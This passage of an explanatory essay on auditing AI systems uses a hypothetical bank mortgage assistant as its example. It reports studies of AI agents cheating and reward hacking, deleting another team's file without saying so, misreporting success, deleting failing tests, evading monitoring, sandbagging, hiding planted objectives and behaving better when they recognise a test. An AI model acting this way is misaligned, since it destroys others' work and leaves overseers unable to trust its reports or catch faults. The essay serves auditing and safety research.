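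Results from ten runs can also vary a lot by chance. If masking a word has no effect and the true rate stays at 80%, ten runs will still give five or fewer right-leaning stories about 3.3% of the time. In a headline of ten such words, there is about a 28% chance that at least one will look like an explanation.

The researchers therefore checked their explanations on headlines they hadn't analysed. They selected the 100 new headlines that most often contained the 20 words that had appeared most consistently in explanations. Of the stories OLMo wrote from these headlines, 49.8% were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the share to 31.4%. Both differences were statistically significant. Explanations of individual prompts thus helped predict the political leaning of stories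 from other prompts, and an auditor of the whole system needs that kind of prediction.

The toxicity results are less convincing. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times on each model, and most never produced toxic text. Llama's worst prompt produced it in 27 of 100 runs on Llama but only 3 of 100 on OLMo. The researchers then had another model write new prompts around five random words. OLMo's output was toxic 3.0% of the time when the words came from explanations and 2.3% when they came from the most troublesome prompts. The paper gives no significance test for this small gap. Both rates were well above the usual 0.6%, so finding the troublesome prompts may have mattered more than explaining them.

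In the sentiment test, paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations reduced OLMo's average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences reduced it to 0.31, almost as much. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the explanations, because in 31.6% of cases the random choice included a sentence named in the explanation.

This approach fixes a defect of output-level explanations. When two customers send the same prompt, the claim that a higher income would have changed the advice can be true for one and false for the other, but a claim about the chance of that advice is true for both. Such a claim still describes only one assembled prompt, though, and a company can still choose among several explanations. PCE-1 often found the maximum of five explanations for a single prompt, so an auditor should ask for all of them.

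PCE-1 also finds nothing if the system behaves badly however the prompt is worded. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result suggests the cause lies in the system rather than the prompt.

### Testing whether a change had any effect

PCE-1 needs a classifier for a characteristic the auditor already has in mind, but after a template change, the reviewers may not know what to look for. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test that instead compares the overall meaning of the answers.

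The reviewers run the saved prompt 20 times with template 6 and 20 times with template 7. An embedding model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then computes a similarity score, $s$, for pairs of answers and collects the scores in two sets:

$$P_0=\{s(y_i,y_j): i<j\}\qquad P_1=\{s(y_i,y'_j)\}$$

Here $y$ is an answer from template 6 and $y'$ is an answer from template 7. $P_0$ shows how much the old answers vary by comparing each pair of them, which gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 scores for 20 answers. $P_1$ compares every old answer with every new one, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 scores. If the template made no difference, an old answer should resemble a new answer about as much as it resembles another old one.

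Rauba and colleagues measure the gap between the two sets with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_b P_0(b)\ln\frac{P_0(b)}{M(b)}+\tfrac12\sum_b P_1(b)\ln\frac{P_1(b)}{M(b)}$$

$P_0(b)$ and $P_1(b)$ are the shares of scores that fall in band $b$, and $M(b)$ is their average. A simple example has only two bands, "similar" and "different". If 152 of the 190 old pairs (80%) and 200 of the 400 mixed pairs (50%) are similar, the average for the "similar" band is 65%. The first sum is 0.054 and the second is 0.047, so the divergence is about 0.051, compared with zero for identical sets.

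A permutation test shows whether 0.051 is more than chance would produce. The software puts all 40 answers in one pool, divides them at random into two groups of 20 and calculates the divergence again. It does this 999 times. If the template had no effect, the real division into old and new answers is just another random division, and its divergence shouldn't stand out. Suppose 12 of the 999 random divisions reach 0.051 or more. Then

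$$p=\frac{1+12}{1+999}=0.013$$

A divergence this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the template probably changed the answers. The software has to shuffle the answers rather than the 590 similarity scores, because the scores aren't independent when each answer appears in many pairs. Shuffling requires no further runs, so the whole test uses 40 outputs.

### What this test can miss

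Rauba and colleagues first tested their method by putting a role-playing instruction, such as "Act as a doctor", before a healthcare question and comparing the answers with those to the plain question. They expected four medical roles to change the answers little and four other roles, such as a comedian or a child, to change them more. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect, while two of the others did. With Gemma 2 9B, three of the medical roles had a significant effect and none of the others did. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust. But Llama 3.1 8B, which they count among the smaller models, matched their expectations as well as GPT-3.5 did, with significant effects for three of the other roles and none of the medical ones.

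Another test used descriptions of patients at risk of heart disease. The researchers changed either a detail that should affect the treatment advice, such as diabetes, or one that shouldn't, such as the patient's name. Phi-3 was the best model when they accepted a 1% false alarm rate, and Mistral 7B was the best when they accepted 5%. They also compared other models' answers to one prompt with GPT-4's, and only the answers from SmolLM and Llama 3.1 differed significantly.

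The results depend heavily on technical choices. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with one of OpenAI's embedding models, but all eight roles did with each of three other embedding models. Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with a measure called energy distance also made all eight effects significant. The comedian and the child usually had the largest effects, so the method seems better at ranking changes than at deciding whether a change matters. A bank that could choose the embedding model after seeing the results could often get the verdict it wanted.

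A nonsignificant result doesn't show that nothing changed. If a new template raised the rate of unsuitable advice from 1% to 3%, there would be a 44% chance that all 40 answers were suitable, and then no analysis of them could reveal the problem. Long prompts can also hide a change. In prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles had a significant effect, and a bank's assembled prompt could be many times longer.

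The formula can also miss a large change. Suppose the assistant recommended fixed and variable rates ten times each under template 6, and recommends variable all 20 times under template 7. Of the 190 pairs of template 6 answers, 90 agree (47%). Of the 400 mixed pairs, 200 agree (50%). These rates are so close that the test would probably find no effect, although the advice has changed drastically. Treating template 7 as the baseline would reveal the change, because all pairs of template 7 answers agree but only half the mixed pairs do. Auditors should run the test in both directions, or count the recommendations if they know which ones matter.

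Running many tests creates the opposite risk. If the bank tests 20 harmless changes and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it has a 64% chance of at least one. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests would then need a $p$ of at most 0.0025, so the result of 0.013 would no longer be significant. With 100 tests the limit would be 0.0005, but the smallest $p$ that 999 shuffles can give is 0.001. The reviewers would need at least 1,999 shuffles, and probably more answers as well, since the stricter limit makes real changes harder to detect.

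### A public record of cheating rates

Auditors can also count how often a system does something wrong, without explaining its outputs or comparing their meanings. The AI security company Gray Swan does this for cheating by AI agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It gives 20 models ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

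Faisal describes a scenario where an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

The large differences in the table are surely real, but the small ones may not be. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, against 0.8% for Astra. A tester would need about 16,400 runs of each model to distinguish two rates this close with the usual error limits. Faisal reports that each variant of a scenario ran five times, so the total for each model is probably far smaller.

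An average over scenarios can also hide very different patterns. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average cheating rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's problem by not giving it that kind of task, but it would have to supervise all of the second model's work. An auditor therefore needs the results for each scenario as well as the average.

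### Who decides what counts as a failure?

Every rate depends on the person or program that labels the outputs. In the political test by Goethals and colleagues, the classifier labeled Llama's stories for the headline "Fed keeps rates steady as it notes lack of further progress on inflation" right-leaning in all ten runs. Llama may slant such stories to the right, or the classifier may associate dry economic reporting with right-leaning newspapers. Someone would have to read the stories to find out.

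Researchers disagree about how well AI judges recognise cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found an AI judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) treats both human inspection and AI judges as potentially unreliable, and instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others and presents its figures as a count of detected cases rather than a definitive measure of any model.

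Labelling errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant gives unsuitable advice in 0.1% of conversations, and a classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of the suitable ones. It will flag about 2.09% of all conversations, which makes the assistant look 21 times worse than it is. If the auditor knows the classifier's error rates, a formula recovers the true figure:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

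Here $q$ is the share of conversations flagged, $f$ is the share of suitable advice wrongly flagged, and $t$ is the share of unsuitable advice caught. In the example, the estimate is (0.02093 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.001, or 0.1%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If the auditor believed $f$ was 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate would double to about 0.2%. For rare failures, it is safer to have experts check every flagged conversation and a random sample of the others.

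### Choosing the test prompts

A measured rate is also an average over the prompts the tester chose. Suppose the assistant gives unsuitable advice to 0.1% of customers with a regular salary and 2% of customers with an irregular income. If 95% of the test prompts describe regular salaries, the bank will measure a rate of about 0.2%. If 40% of its customers have irregular incomes, the actual rate across all customers is 0.86%. Running the same test set more times would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the actual rate. The bank can correct the estimate by weighting each group of prompts by its share of the logs, provided it has identified the groups whose rates differ.

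A model's behavior can also change with the difficulty of the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Simple changes to the test environment that made cheating harder reduced it by 88%. The cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and an auditor shouldn't assume it will hold in the bank's own software.

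The behaviour of other agents can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents drawn from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing another agent's cheat, and 94% copied it when it had been accepted. Testing agents separately would therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team. Because the agents' failures aren't independent, the usual formulas for the number of test runs would also overstate how much the tester knows.

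Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the tests, but a bank can't easily judge whether the tasks resemble its own. The bank would still need to run its own tests with mortgage questions.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises it is being tested. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which four models faced 24 versions of a simple sorting task, some of them impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4's written reasoning sometimes included a judgement about whether it was in a test or in real use, so the researchers could compare how often it cheated in each case.

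Such a comparison is useful but inconclusive. The runs in which a model mentions a test may differ from the others in other ways, and a model that recognises a test may not mention it, just as models often fail to mention hints that changed their answers. The resulting error could be large. For example, a model might recognise 80% of tests and never cheat in those, but cheat 5% of the time otherwise. Testers would then measure a cheating rate of 1%, however many tests they ran, while users would experience a rate of 5%.

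The best remedy is probably to measure behaviour in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work. Sampling real sessions avoids artificial prompts and most of the problem of models recognising that they are being tested, but it can only find harm that has already reached users.

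The bank could do the same with its logs. Mortgage advisers could read 2,995 randomly chosen conversations to test the claim that fewer than one in a thousand contains unsuitable advice. If they found no unsuitable advice, the bank could be 95% confident in the claim, as long as the advisers judged correctly and the system stayed the same. If they found one case, they would need a total sample of about 4,700 conversations with no further cases. At five minutes per conversation, the smaller sample would take about 250 hours to read. A bank can afford to pay for that time far more easily than a customer or a consumer group can.

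## What does an auditor gain from access to the model's internals and to the company?

Reading thousands of conversations can show the bank's reviewers how often BankGPT gives unsuitable advice, but not what training left inside the model or whether the provider already knew about the problem. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read outputs will miss serious faults. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also want auditors to have more access, because of their theorem about how many cases it takes to catch a false explanation. So far, the case for access to the company looks stronger than the case for access to the model's internals, which has given mixed results in experiments.

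### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish the following kinds. The examples apply them to the mortgage assistant.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs | Count how often the assistant recommends an unsuitable product |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities | Read off the 9.0% probability of "offset" |
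| White-box | Inspect the weights and activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model | Check whether the model represents the customer's sex |
| Outside-the-box | See the code, training data, documentation, deployment details and results of internal tests | Check whether the old customer-service transcripts contained unsuitable advice |

Even a little internal information can greatly reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. With grey-box access, the auditor learns the probability of "offset" from a single query. An auditor who saw only the outputs would need about 3,150 runs to estimate it to within one percentage point.

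White-box access adds gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. An auditor can use them to search for prompts that make a model fail. The search often finds strings that look like gibberish, which human testers would be very unlikely to try. Such strings matter more for deliberate misuse than for mortgage customers, who don't type them. Outsiders can get part of the benefit without white-box access. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models.

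Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for abilities that a developer has tried to remove, since training on a small number of harmful examples can bring them back. This matters to the bank because it fine-tunes the provider's model itself and could accidentally undo a safety measure.

White-box access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only try examples, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to users' politics. If it succeeds, that proves little, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it. BankGPT presumably represents a customer's sex whenever the customer mentions it, so this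 test would rarely clear it of discrimination.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors assess responsibility. Internal test results show auditors where to look and whether the developer knew about a risk. Training data can show where a fault came from. For example, researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

### The hidden-objectives experiment

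Researchers can test the value of access by giving auditors a model with a deliberately planted fault. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a model that had a secret aim. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

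Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams combined searches of the training data, unusual prompts, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

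The result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The researchers had planted the aim partly through documents about reward models, so a search of the training data could lead almost straight to it. Finding it that way would be evidence for the value of outside-the-box access rather than interpretability. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

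### Do interpretability tools beat plain questioning?

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because people can't forget the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which had this problem, a single team tried to work out which of ten models were sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. Black-box access was not enough to identify them, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Several interpretability methods looked promising, but only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. The paper warns that this is weak evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

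Sheshadri and colleagues audited their 56 models with hidden behaviours using an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of a human team. Unlike a human team, the agent can start afresh for each audit. The agent investigated a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every model with each set of tools.

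| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model finishes an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

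The three most successful tools are black-box methods, and they were this successful only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them. Honesty steering, a white-box method, made results worse because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

Other white-box tools helped with some models. Together, the white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four points on those with the strongest training against confessing. One of the best cases was a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance, the agent asked about AI policy and found the bias in 8 of 16. But it found the bias in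 15 of 16 with either text completion or prefilling, using prompts from the second model.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking. White-box tools helped an AI auditor guess what models were concealing, but prefilling helped more. One of the models, for example, behaved as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it.

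A bank's customer can't do any of this, because a chat window doesn't let people write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format. So even these black-box results support giving auditors more access than the public has.

### When a model explains itself falsely

If a model explains its decisions truthfully, a white-box tool may have little left to reveal. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) tested this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a secret rule that used one to four of those pieces. For instance, a model might decide to break a safety policy when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third to give no explanation, and a third to state a false rule based on unrelated details.

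Zhong and colleagues showed an AI agent ten of a model's decisions and had it predict others. When the models' explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit. The researchers' analysis suggests that gradients track which details drive the decision, while the other tools mostly reflect which details are present.

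They also prove a limit on what any such tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded decisions, $V$ is the model's explanation, and $W$ is the tool's output. $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best accuracy achievable when predicting the decision $Y$ on a new case $X$ from the given evidence. The term $I$ measures how much information about $Y$ the tool adds to the other evidence. If it adds none, accuracy doesn't improve. If $I$ is 0.02, accuracy improves by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points.

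### Faults that nobody planted

A planted fault may be easier to see inside a model than a natural one, because narrow training can leave obvious traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues therefore looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). An AI investigator read 30 answers to each prompt, picked out an unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

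In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that picks random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 answers. It had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

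The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Three white-box tools that had helped to find planted faults, including sparse autoencoders, didn't improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool produces plain-language descriptions of activations, and these included the causal relationship for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

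In this test, the agent could read activations but not change them, which put the tools at a disadvantage. But an auditor who can edit prompts hardly needs the tools here, since a complete investigation done that way cost only about $1 to $2.

Results also vary from one fault to another. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports tests on models with planted biases in clinical decisions. All three white-box tools helped auditors identify racial bias, but steering made them worse at identifying age bias. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that current white-box tools do not clearly help auditing agents.

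BankGPT's auditors could still use white-box tools to get ideas for tests. If a feature related to commissions were active whenever the assistant recommended a certain mortgage, the auditors would have good reason to run the prompt with and without any mention of commissions. The evidence would be the change in how often the assistant recommended the mortgage, not the feature alone.

### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

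Outside-the-box access is useful only if someone decides who should examine what. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes three layers of audit, each of which informs the others. The last column shows how these layers might work for the bank.

| Audit | What it examines | What it might pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management | The training data contains few people with irregular incomes |
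| Model | The model's capabilities and limits after initial training, before anyone adapts it | The model makes more mistakes about irregular incomes |
| Application | The finished product's purpose, legal compliance and effects over time | Customers with irregular incomes are getting unsuitable advice |

Without the first two audits, the bank's auditor would have to discover the weakness from the bad advice it caused. The provider might never learn that the gap in its data was harming anyone if the third audit were not done. The application audit has to be continuous because the bank can change its prompts and catalogue at any time.

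Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing applications is not enough because some risks, such as those that come from training data, are easier to deal with earlier. They acknowledge that no audit can identify every risk and that people disagree about what counts as fair. They also note that developers keep retraining open models and uploading new versions, so it is hard to know which version to audit and when. The proposal leaves open who should do the audits and what should happen after a bad result. Audits at each layer could still miss cascades of the kind that Neumann and Singh describe.

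### Producing explanations and governing them

An auditor of the bank could also ask whether it can explain its decisions in general. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) calls this explanation governance, which means making sure that an organisation can explain its decisions to the required standard, across all cases and over time. It distinguishes this from explanation generation, which means producing an account of one prediction, for example with SHAP.

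Pathak measures this with an "Explainability Debt Score", the share of sampled decisions for which even the best available explanation falls below a set quality. In the case study, the quality score was

$$Q = 0.5\,C + 0.3\,A + 0.2\,S$$

where $C$ is how much of the prediction the top features account for, $A$ is how far SHAP and LIME agree, and $S$ is how stable explanations of similar decisions are over time. An explanation with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.79 and passes the threshold of 0.75. If $A$ falls to 0.4, it gets 0.73 and fails.

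The distinction is useful, but the score isn't ready to use as audit evidence. It doesn't test whether removing the highlighted features changes the result, and it penalises disagreement between SHAP and LIME, which can disagree without either being wrong. Pathak tried it on only one system, a fraud detector whose accuracy stayed at 98.46% while its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 in a year. The score was still below the limit of 0.25 at the audit in week 52, although the paper says a trend line at week 26 correctly predicted that it would pass the limit at around week 50. That date is also inconsistent with the stated rise of 0.008 a week, which would have taken the score from 0.17 at week 26 to the limit by week 36. Pathak leaves language models to future work, partly because their outputs vary from run to run.

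In a simpler version of the idea, the bank could sample 500 of BankGPT's answers and count how many have both a complete record and an explanation that passes a removal test. If 23% of the sample failed this check, the failure rate across all of BankGPT's answers would probably be within about four percentage points of that.

### An outside review of Anthropic

The developers of the most capable models have begun to let outsiders examine their claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment, which occurs when a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring what the models do inside the company. These claims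 all concern whole systems or the organisation around them, not single answers.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this section for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is a poor guide to future models, because the main reason for it will weaken as capabilities improve.

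The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Outside-the-box access clearly helped here, even though the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

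METR has since had deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive data that it hasn't published. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that deep access in another project had let it state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It also recommended assessing a whole company at regular intervals, instead of one model at its release.

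### Secrets, security and cost

Companies have good reasons to worry about letting auditors in. Someone could steal the weights or learn how to misuse the model, and rivals could profit from leaked training methods. Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** auditors run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. They could develop the tests on a mock model first.
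- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites.
- **Legal:** auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow professional standards, as financial auditors do.

The technical option needs careful design, because someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from other data the interface returns. Auditors also need good security. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit with AI providers. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Casper and colleagues argue, however, that a company's own staff may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

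Cost is a stronger objection for the bank, which may not be able to pay specialists and can't give auditors weights it doesn't have. The three-layer scheme would help, because many banks could rely on the same audit of the provider and its model. If that audit cost £2 million and the 200 firms using the model split the cost equally, each would pay £10,000, plus the cost of auditing its own application.

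### Can an auditor be independent of the company that lets it in?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with ties this close would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

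The point about authority seems the most serious. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR published strong criticism. This is evidence that such reviews have some value, but it doesn't show what would happen if a finding threatened a product launch. The November terms were better because Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether its conclusions depended on anything redacted. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR still lacks the powers of a banking supervisor, who can inspect a bank without its permission.

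Reviews can still change what a company does. In May, METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier Anthropic report and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

Even an independent auditor with full access needs a testable claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk, researchers have no settled way to measure it, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. The bank is in an easier position because mortgage advisers can usually agree on whether a product suits a customer.
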